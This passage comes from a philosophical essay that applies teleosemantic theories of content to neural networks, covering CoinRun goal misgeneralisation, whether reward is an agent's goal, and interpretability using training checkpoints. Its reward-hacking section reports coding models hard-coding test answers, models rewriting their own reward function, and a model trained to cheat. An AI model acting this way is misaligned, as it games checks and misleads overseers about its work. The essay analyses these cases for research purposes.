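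Different scoring rules could also give the same information different functions. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's activations carry information about how likely its answers are to be true. If errors carry no penalty, this information can help the model choose its best guess, but training does not favour using it to withhold an answer. If errors lose a point, training favours connecting it to "I don't know". In Dretske's terms, the penalty recruits an indicator to control whether the model answers.

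Suppose three models give the same false birthday with 20% confidence. The first has only been pretrained, so its answer may succeed as likely text. The second was rewarded for true answers and not penalized for errors. It was right to guess by the standard of its training, but the guess failed. Most of its guesses at this confidence will fail, but the ones that succeed explain why it keeps guessing. The third was trained with a penalty of 1 for errors. Its answer is false, and by the standard of its training, it shouldn't have given it.

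Rewarding a model for telling the truth doesn't necessarily train it to avoid falsehoods. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers by truthfulness. These judges would have to decide where to rank "I don't know". If they put it below a confident guess that might be right, they would be training the model to guess.

### Whether accuracy would do as well

Researchers can measure accuracy by comparing each output with the right answer and counting the mismatches. Neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Kalai and colleagues needed a theory of content to get their results, which rely on correlations, probabilities and scores.

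An engineer can't tell from an accuracy score alone whether to clean the lens, restore the weights or change the training. But they can find out by investigating the cause of the error, without asking what any state represents.

Teleosemantics seems to predict how removing a response affects a network's accuracy. If a unit responds to texture because this helped the network recognise dogs, removing the response should make the network worse at classifying ordinary pictures. Removing a bug should have little effect, because the bug never helped. There is some evidence for the first prediction. Buckner reports that when researchers removed non-robust features from the training pictures, networks resisted attacks better but became less accurate on natural images. However, we could have predicted the same thing just by knowing that the texture is useful and the bug isn't.

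The two accounts differ more clearly when something stops being useful. Suppose the texture came from a type of camera that nobody uses any more. Measuring the network's accuracy on new pictures would show that the texture unit no longer helps. According to teleosemantics, the unit still has its old function, so it can still be right or wrong about the texture, or about dogs. This claim concerns which standard applies to the unit and adds no prediction about what the network will do with the next picture.

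## Desires and the content of learned goals

A desire is satisfied or unsatisfied rather than true or false, so its content is whatever would satisfy it. If training gives an agent goals, a theory of content should specify what would satisfy them, even in situations that never came up in training.

### What satisfies a desire

We often work out what people want from what they do and believe. In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau (1993) argues that this leaves something out, because the same action can fit different pairs of beliefs and desires. A woman walking to the corner shop may want chocolate and believe that the shop sells it, or want a newspaper and believe that the shop sells newspapers. We could define her desire as being for whatever her actions would bring about if her beliefs were true, and call her beliefs true when acting on them would satisfy her desires, but then each definition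 relies on the other. Papineau compares this to solving a single equation with two unknowns.

He avoids the circularity by appealing to functions. On his theory, a desire is satisfied by the result it is supposed to produce, meaning the result that explains why evolution or learning favoured the desire.

One rival theory, that a desire is for whatever makes it go away, faces two counterexamples. Eating salted peanuts can make people want more of them, and people sometimes stop wanting grapes because they can't reach them. Papineau also rejects Dretske's view that a desire is for whatever result strengthens the behaviour that led to it. He has often satisfied his desire for chocolate by going to the corner shop, yet has never come to want a visit to the shop for its own sake. A defender of Dretske could answer that Papineau's habit of going there has probably grown stronger anyway.

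Papineau regards reinforcement as a more primitive way of getting the same benefits. An animal that can reason may want food and believe that pressing a lever will bring it, whereas one that relies entirely on reinforcement can only come to want to press the lever.

Timothy Schroeder also ties desire to reward. On his theory, as Tan explains in *Can machines have desires?*, a system wants something if it is set up so that representing that thing as having happened produces a learning signal, which changes the system in ways that make it better at getting that thing. In mammals, dopamine seems to carry this signal. Pleasure often comes with desire but isn't essential. In a 1991 study, people addicted to heroin pressed a lever 3,000 times in 45 minutes for a dose of morphine so small that they had rated it worthless, but they wouldn't do this for salt water. Tan concludes that some reinforcement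 learners could have desires, since the theory doesn't require them to feel anything.

Millikan treats desires much like instructions. As Artiga explains, a directive representation on Millikan's theory has the function of guiding the system that uses it toward producing some effect, and that effect is its content. Simple representations like the beaver's tail slap also describe a condition.

These theories differ about an animal that seeks sweet food. Suppose a liking for sweetness spread among its ancestors because it led them to the sugar in ripe fruit, and someone now gives the animal a sweetener with no calories. On Millikan's theory, the animal probably desires sugar, because sweetness alone never helped its ancestors, so the sweetener doesn't satisfy the desire. Papineau has noted that a desire for something sweet has a series of functions, including getting sugar into the body and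 raising the metabolism. If the most immediate function determines what the desire is for, as with the frog's prey-catching system, the animal wants something sweet and the sweetener satisfies it. This isn't certain, because Papineau says the frog's signal is about insects, not specks, and sugar could correspond to the insect.

For Dretske and Schroeder, whether an animal wants sweetness or sugar depends on how it learns. The animal wants sweetness if the taste alone strengthens the behavior that led to it, and sugar if the behavior is strengthened only when sugar reaches the gut. Schroeder's theory also requires the animal to represent what it wants, so we would still have to know whether the state that triggers the learning signal represents sweetness or sugar.

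### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

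Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but scores badly because it appears to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The follow-up suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

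The agents in the original experiment had two parts, a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come and an actor that chooses the moves and learns from those estimates. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference. The researchers also replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there.

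The agent might have wanted to move right, to reach the wall, to get the coin or to get the reward. It might also have wanted the coin but been wrong about where the coin was. The same run to the right fits both an unintended desire and a mistaken belief, which is Papineau's problem of the two unknowns.

Millikan's theory suggests that the agent has a mistaken belief. Training kept the state that drives the agent because it led the agent to coins when they were to the right. The state therefore describes the coin as being to the right and directs the agent to go there and get it. When the agent has already passed the coin, the description is false and the agent doesn't carry out the instruction.

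Papineau's remarks about reinforcement suggest an unintended desire. An agent that can't reason about means and ends may come to want the means, which here is going to the end of the level. This fits the behaviour better, but it's hard to say which of the results leading to the reward the agent wants. The most immediate result of the agent's state is moving right, and an agent that wanted that would have satisfied its desire well before it neared the end.

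We can apply Schroeder's theory by working out the learning signal. For the critic, this is a temporal difference error like DQN's, though we omit the discount here. Suppose the critic's estimate is 9 points when the agent reaches the wall. If the coin is there, the agent gets 10 points and the level ends, so the signal is 10 − 9 = 1 and training strengthens the last move. If there is no coin and the critic's estimate from the next position is 2 points, the signal is 0 + 2 − 9 = −7, and training would weaken the move. So the wall isn't a reward in Schroeder's sense, however high the critic's estimate is. But the agents weren't learning during the test, so the theory, taken literally, might imply that they had no desires by then.

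Butlin's account is about the goals of whole systems, not the contents of their states. On this account, training by reward gives a system the goal of getting more reward over each episode. That goal sets a standard for what the system does, whether or not the system represents any goal, and an agent that runs past the coin fails to meet it.

| Theory | Likely content of the agent's goal | If it reaches the end without the coin |
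|---|---|---|
| Papineau | Reach the end of the level | Satisfied |
| Millikan | Go right and get the coin | Not satisfied |
| Dretske | Touch the coin | Not satisfied |
| Schroeder | Touch the coin, or get the reward | Not satisfied |
| Butlin | Get more reward over the episode | Not satisfied |

### When training never separates two outcomes

During training, the agent reached the end of the level whenever it got the coin, but the game awards points for touching the coin, not for reaching the end. On a historical theory of content, this is some reason to count the coin as the learned goal. It isn't decisive, because the agent had to reach the end to get the coin.

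In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the training history is even less help in deciding what the agent wanted. The agent was rewarded in training only for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When later mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Because the rewarded object was both yellow and a line, the agent's past successes give no reason to say that it wanted yellow things rather than lines, or the other way round. The test shows that the agent follows colour, but not whether doing so is a mistake. Langosco and colleagues say it is a case of goal misgeneralisation *if* the agent is meant to collect lines, and what it is meant to collect depends on what people wanted.

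We could say the agent's goal has both contents, as Bergman does for the frog's signal. Bergman argues that this is harmless when the contents complement each other, since each describes part of the same success. That was true of the yellow line. In the test maze, though, going to the gem satisfies only one of the contents, so saying the goal has both doesn't tell us whether the agent succeeded.

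More varied training can produce a history that favours getting the coin over reaching the end of the level. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 2% of training levels. An agent that always gets the coin averages 10 points a level, while one that heads for the end and happens to pick up 59% of the moved coins averages about 9.92. The difference is small, but over 100,000 levels the coin is away from the end in 2,000. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and this was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

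### Whether the agent wants the reward

Every coin also brought a reward, so perhaps the agent wanted the reward and the coin was only a means to it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto propose in their textbook on reinforcement learning that we can think of all of an agent's goals as maximising its expected total reward. A step can have value without being rewarding itself, such as pressing the switch for the light agent or, in Haas's example from *Reinforcement learning*, grinding beans to make coffee.

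Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that treating reward as an agent's goal misdescribes what training does to the agent. Suppose we reward a robot for putting rubbish away. The reward strengthens the parts of its network that recognise rubbish, look for it and pick it up, and none of those parts has to be about the reward. Turner concludes that agents trained this way won't come to value reward for its own sake above everything else. He also argues that the size of a reward affects how training changes the agent, but doesn't give the agent a measure of how good an outcome is.

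Reward in training has much the same role as reproduction in evolution. Langosco and colleagues note that people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution favoured those concerns because they led to descendants. Reward still matters to a teleosemanticist because it helps to explain why each useful part of the robot's network is there. But reward, like the tumour detector's loss, helps to explain all the useful parts equally, so it can't account for the differences in what they represent.

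Turner's critics reply that some systems do pursue reward. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued that a broad range of algorithms do so, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. R-Max, the system that looks ahead using tables of predicted states and rewards, seems a clear case. If we changed its reward table so that coins were worth nothing and gems were worth 10 points, it would start going for gems immediately. The CoinRun agent would need more training before it did the same. R-Max could still run past a coin, though, if its tables recorded the reward as being at the end of the level.

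In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx suggests that an agent could treat reward as evidence of what is valuable. In the usual model, reward both teaches the agent and is its goal, so a faulty counter that awards unearned points still gives the agent what it wants. In de Font Reaulx's model, the counter misleads the agent about what is valuable, which the agent can also learn about in other ways. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories.

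To show that this doesn't require values to exist in the world, de Font Reaulx imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing is holy. This case is awkward for teleosemantics, because if nothing was ever holy, holiness can't explain any past success. A teleosemanticist would have to build the content of Kurt's desire from simpler concepts that have a history of success, or say that Kurt wants something else, such as the approval of his church.

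### What reward hacking shows

Language models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes score well without doing the task. For example, a coding model may write the expected test answers into its program. This kind of cheating was common in leading models by 2025. People call it reward hacking, which makes it sound as if the models want reward. Turner has since replied that the phrase covers both finding an unintended way to meet the test and trying to increase the reward for its own sake. Almost all known cases are of the first kind.

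A model that hard-codes the answers to its tests might want the tests to pass, to look as if it has finished, or to get the reward. Its written reasoning may not help us tell which. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it might be speaking loosely about doing well, repeating what it has read about AI systems, or treating the reward as a means to something else.

The same difficulty arises when training selects among these motives. Suppose a model acts from a wish to fix the code in 80% of tasks, to pass the tests in 10%, and to get reward in 10%. When it wants to fix the code, it makes an honest attempt and passes 60% of the time. When it has either of the other two motives, it also cheats if it can, and passes 68% of the time. If training multiplies each motive's share by a factor proportional to e^(β × pass rate), with β at 10, the wish to fix the code falls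 to about 64% and the other two rise to about 18% each. Tests that allow cheating therefore favour both of the other motives over the wish to fix the code, but they can't favour either of those two over the other, however long training lasts, because both have the same pass rate.

A better test offers the model a choice between doing the task without reward and getting the reward without doing the task. In an experiment by Anthropic, models that had learned simpler ways of cheating had the chance to rewrite their own reward function. They did so in fewer than 1 in 500 of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence that those models did not strongly desire reward, although they might have wanted it and learned not to tamper.

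The result may not hold for later systems. The CoinRun agent couldn't have had thoughts about reward when its training began, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that seek it. If thinking about how to increase its reward leads a model to answers that score well, training will strengthen that way of thinking. A state that represents reward and stays in use because it helps produce reward would be a good candidate for a desire for reward on any of these theories. Turner has given up one of his 2022 arguments for this reason, though he still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that seeks reward unless something else pushes it toward doing so.

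### What a goal is for and what the agent will do

We have to look at a goal state's past to know what it has the function of producing, but to know what the agent will do in new conditions, we have to examine how the agent works now or test it.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by the agent's behaviour. They compare how likely an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how likely it would be if it were following a fixed routine. For an agent in a small grid world that reliably went to where its target used to be, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. It gave about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started somewhere else. The method doesn't use the agent's training history, so it can identify a goal that training never rewarded.

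In the follow-up to CoinRun, two agents with the same history of rewards behaved differently. The standard agent and another, called ACE, both trained on levels with the coin at the end. ACE then continued to learn on levels where the coin had moved, but received no information about reward there. ACE went back and got the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

Every coin that earned either agent a reward was at the end of a level. If rewarded successes determine what a goal is for, the two agents' goals have the same function, whether that is to get the coin or to reach the end. Yet only one agent went back. To predict this, we would have to know how each agent's network responds to a coin in an unfamiliar place.

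## Whether training history helps explain how a network works

To learn why only one of two CoinRun agents went back for the coin, we would have to look inside their networks. Mechanistic interpretability does this kind of work, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes as trying to explain models' behaviour by uncovering its causal mechanisms. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note that the term's narrowest technical sense requires a causal claim, while a broader sense covers any study of a model's insides. If researchers can explain a network's behaviour by its causal mechanisms without mentioning its training, a historical theory of function may add little to the science, even if it is right about content.

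### Reading, removing and swapping

Suppose one layer of our classifier has three units. A picture of a dog gives them activations of 5, 2 and 1, and a picture of a horse gives them 0, 3 and 4. The score for "dog" is twice the first activation minus the second, so the dog scores 8 and the horse scores −3.

A probe like those used to decode the board from Othello-GPT's activations could distinguish the dog from the horse using either the first unit or the third, even though the third unit has no effect on the score.

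In ablation, researchers remove part of a network and see what changes. Setting the first activation to 0 lowers the dog's score from 8 to −2, while setting the third to 0 changes nothing. In patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another. Copying the dog's activation of 5 into the horse's run raises the horse's score from −3 to 7.

Ablation and patching show that the first unit affects the score now. The results would be the same if training had favoured the unit for responding to dogs or to grass that happened to surround them, or if someone had set the weights by hand.

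In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when part of a language model represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Probing helps test the first criterion and ablation the second, but the third is harder to test. Suppose researchers patch a unit's activation so that a network shown a horse treats it as a dog. The patched state is a misrepresentation if the unit represents dogs, but it is correct if the unit represents "dog or dimly lit horse" and the horse is dimly lit.

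Measuring information more precisely wouldn't show whether a state is wrong. Baker and colleagues describe someone wearing glasses that reverse left and right, so that she reaches left for things on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. We call them wrong because she misses what she reaches for. To call a network's states wrong for the same reason, we would first have to say what counts as missing for a network.

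### Egan's case against proper functions

Egan argues in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* that scientists who treat the mind as a computer already have a standard of error that doesn't depend on history. They notice that a system succeeds at some task, propose that it computes a certain mathematical function, and explain why computing that function helps in the system's usual surroundings. For example, one theory explains how a desert ant gets home by proposing that it computes the direction and distance to its nest.

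Egan illustrates the standard with an adding device, whose physical states we interpret as numbers. If the device goes into the states for 57 and 43 and then into the state for 100, it has added correctly. If it ends in the state for 99, it has made a mistake. If it ends in a state that stands for no number, it has malfunctioned. We can tell these outcomes apart without knowing where the device came from.

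Egan also thinks teleosemanticists have "the order of explanation backwards". In toads, certain midbrain cells respond to moving worm-like shapes and make the toad turn towards them. Researchers could say what selection had favoured these cells for only after mapping their responses, and by then they had already explained how the toad recognises prey. For Egan, calling the cells' activity a representation is just a convenient way of describing what they respond to.

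Much research on networks explains how they work without considering their training history. For example, we can explain how a small network does clock arithmetic by describing the circles in which it arranges numbers, without asking how those circles formed. A chance duplicate of a trained network would also give the same outputs as the original, so training has no effect on a network's current outputs beyond setting its weights.

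But the adder's answer is a mistake only because we chose addition as the standard. A device that gives 99 for 57 + 43 and the right answer to every other sum perfectly computes a different function. Likewise, a classifier that labels a dimly lit horse "dog" computes its own function correctly. We can call the label a mistake only by comparing the classifier with some other function, such as one that labels every animal correctly.

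Egan could answer that we chose the function when we set out to explain how the classifier recognises dogs. That answer is enough for most engineering, but it makes the standard depend on what we wanted to explain. If training gives networks functions at all, it provides a standard that doesn't depend on that choice.

### Saphra's case for studying development

In *Interpretability Creationism*, Naomi Saphra (2023) criticises the habit of analysing only finished models. She gives the example of the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Europeans once believed that this honoured the host, which fed the cuckoo chick even more eagerly than its own. Watching the feeding wouldn't have corrected them, but knowing how the cuckoo's way of life evolved lets us see that the host is being tricked.

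Interventions can also mislead us. Removing part of a network can give the later layers activations unlike any they received in training, and they may behave erratically for that reason alone. Saphra suggests that some features of a finished model could be leftovers, like the human tailbone, or side effects that were never useful. Language models first learn to predict words from short sequences and only later learn more of the structure of language, so some early machinery might remain after it stops helping. Her suspicion is reasonable, but she doesn't identify a part of a real model that looked useful but turned out to be a leftover.

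Saphra describes a case from her own research in which history mattered. She and her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the resulting classifiers fell into clusters that handled new data differently. Training seemed to have trapped them in separate regions, but those in one cluster might just have been slower and would eventually have joined the other. To investigate, the team looked at checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training. Classifiers near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it over time, although some others moved to the better cluster.

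Saphra accepts that causal claims require interventions and that some claims don't require any history. She jokes that even ancient people knew that eyes see, hearts pump blood and "brains are refrigerators". Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and later researchers corrected this by studying brains rather than their evolution.

### What checkpoints can show

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traced how language models come to use labelled examples in a prompt. The researchers tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved at points from 21 billion to 4 trillion tokens into training, and five checkpoints of the larger OLMo-2 7B. They used thirty prompts in which two labels appeared twice each and another thirty in which four labels appeared once each. The smaller model copied labels before it learned to withhold them. The larger model could already do both at the first checkpoint,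 and learned to retrieve the right label later.

| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repeated label | Present at the first checkpoint | Present at the first checkpoint |
| Usually giving no label when none repeats | Appears between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Present at 42 billion tokens, the first checkpoint |
| Retrieving the label that goes with the right class | Never appears | Appears by 630 billion tokens |

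The smaller model gave a repeated label to at least 60% of the prompts without one at its first three checkpoints, and to at most 17% at its last three. The researchers also removed sixteen attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another), chosen because they respond to repeated tokens. Even at the smaller model's first checkpoint, removing them turned a slight preference for the repeated label (a margin of +0.11) into a strong preference against it (−1.96).

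The larger model could copy labels before it could retrieve the right one, so retrieval can't explain why its copying heads formed. If the model now uses them for retrieval too, that use came later. An ablation of the finished model would show both uses but not which came first.

The order doesn't prove that training kept the heads because they copied labels. To test that, researchers could remove the heads at several checkpoints and measure how much the model's loss on its training text rose, since gradient descent responds to that loss. They could also train another model on text with far fewer repetitions and see whether the heads still formed. Historical claims about function therefore need interventions, as claims about the present do, but at more than one time.

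Training histories can also be misleading. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted a single set of features to many checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B. About 24% of the features peaked early in training and then faded. When the researchers fitted a new set without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%, although the model was the same. Looking at the original features only from step 256 onwards still gave about 25%, so the difference came from which checkpoints were included in the fit. Someone who had fitted only one of these sets could have reached a convincing conclusion about how much early machinery Pythia discards, without seeing that it depended on the choice of checkpoints.

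### A test case from July 2026

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic claim that a small part of the activity in some language models functions something like a global workspace. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that we become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

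To find this part, they calculate how a small change to the activations h in one layer affects the final layer, at the same token or a later one. They average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Combining J with the model's last step, which turns final-layer activations into token scores, gives a direction in the layer for each token. Activations that lie along the direction for "spider" tend to make the model more likely to say "spider", now or later. The researchers call combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

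For example, a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped that direction's activity with that of the direction for "ant", the answer became "6".

| Claim about the J-space | Some of the evidence | What a training history could add |
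|---|---|---|
| The model can report its contents | Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changes the sport that the model says it thought of | Whether useful reports helped to keep it in place |
| Instructions can change its contents | "Orange" appears while a model told to concentrate on citrus fruits copies an unrelated sentence | When this control developed |
| It carries unspoken steps of reasoning | Swaps redirected 70% of two-step answers in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Whether it formed before such reasoning |
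| Many processes can use the same content | Swapping "France" for "China" gave the right new answer to questions about its capital, language and continent | Which of these uses came first |
| Routine tasks don't depend on it | After a swap from Spanish to French, the model names a French author but still continues a Spanish text in Spanish | Whether those tasks once depended on it |
| It is small but widely broadcast | It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, yet later layers amplify it strongly | Whether the amplification grew as more processes used it |
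| Post-training gives it the Assistant's point of view | On reading of a Tylenol overdose, "dangerous" appears in the post-trained model but not in the base model | Which stage of post-training caused this |

The claims about reporting, reasoning, shared use and routine tasks rest mainly on interventions in trained models, and no discovery about training would undo the results. The interventions are good evidence, although not every swap worked. Across a wider set of questions like those about France, swaps at normal strength succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. In another experiment, the J-space part of a concept's activation pattern made up only 6–7% of its variance, but swapping that part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped.

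The claim about instructions relies on reading the J-space under different prompts, and the claim about size and broadcast relies mostly on measuring activations and weights. Only the claim about post-training already involves training history, because it compares a model at two stages.

Gurnee and colleagues also propose that learning systems develop a shared format like the J-space under the right computational pressures, because it would let a model write a result once and use it in many places. Swaps in a finished model can't test this proposal. The researchers know that the J-space exists before post-training, but not when it appears in pretraining or whether it appears suddenly. If the J-space came before two-step reasoning, the benefits of that reasoning couldn't explain its origin, though they might explain why it lasted.

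They also suggest that the J-space consists of words because words are all that a language model can produce. If so, models that generate images might develop a visual part. Testing this would require comparing models with different training. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* says that the workspace hypothesis seems to have made useful predictions, but warns that it's easy to read too much into an analysis made after the fact.

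A network's training history isn't easy to recover. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a data release by one developer, provides calculations of this kind for 24 checkpoints. The developer made four wrong attempts that all produced plausible numbers. Even with the right method, the usual measure of similarity gave 0.509 between a random network and the trained one, because much of each activation passes through the layers unchanged. Subtracting that part reduced the similarity to 0.008. The release doesn't test whether the directions perform any of a workspace's functions at each checkpoint. *The Ignition Index* (2026) used a different workspace-like measure on 19 checkpoints each of two Pythia models. In the smaller model, the average was 67% higher after step 256 than before it, but the larger model had no significant jump.

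An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how knowing a network's training history can correct a plausible explanation of its states. They examined a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on invented documents about cheating at coding tasks, then trained by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent in its J-space. These states were already present after the fine-tuning, before any reward, though someone who saw only the cheating model might conclude that reward had produced them. Reinforcement learning then strengthened them, perhaps because they helped the model to cheat, though nobody has shown this.

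In another experiment, the researchers changed the training history. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work, then tested it without interruptions. Its average dishonesty score on 27 transcripts fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The ablation showed that the new states helped lower dishonesty, and comparing the model before and after training showed that they came from the training.

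### Questions that need a history

We don't need a network's training history to find out what it will do with an input, which parts produce the output, or whether the output is correct by a standard we have chosen. We don't strictly need it to predict the effects of further training either, because those depend on the present weights, the new data and the settings of the training program, including any running averages it has saved.

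We need a network's training history to find out where one of its parts came from and whether that part stayed because of what it did. On a historical theory of content, we also need this history to determine whether a state misrepresents something by the standard set during training.

Developers can also use training history to predict what future models will be like. Networks with identical weights behave alike, but the next model will have different weights. To predict whether it will also have a J-space, or states associated with cheating, developers need to know which training conditions produce them, and they can't learn that by examining one finished network.
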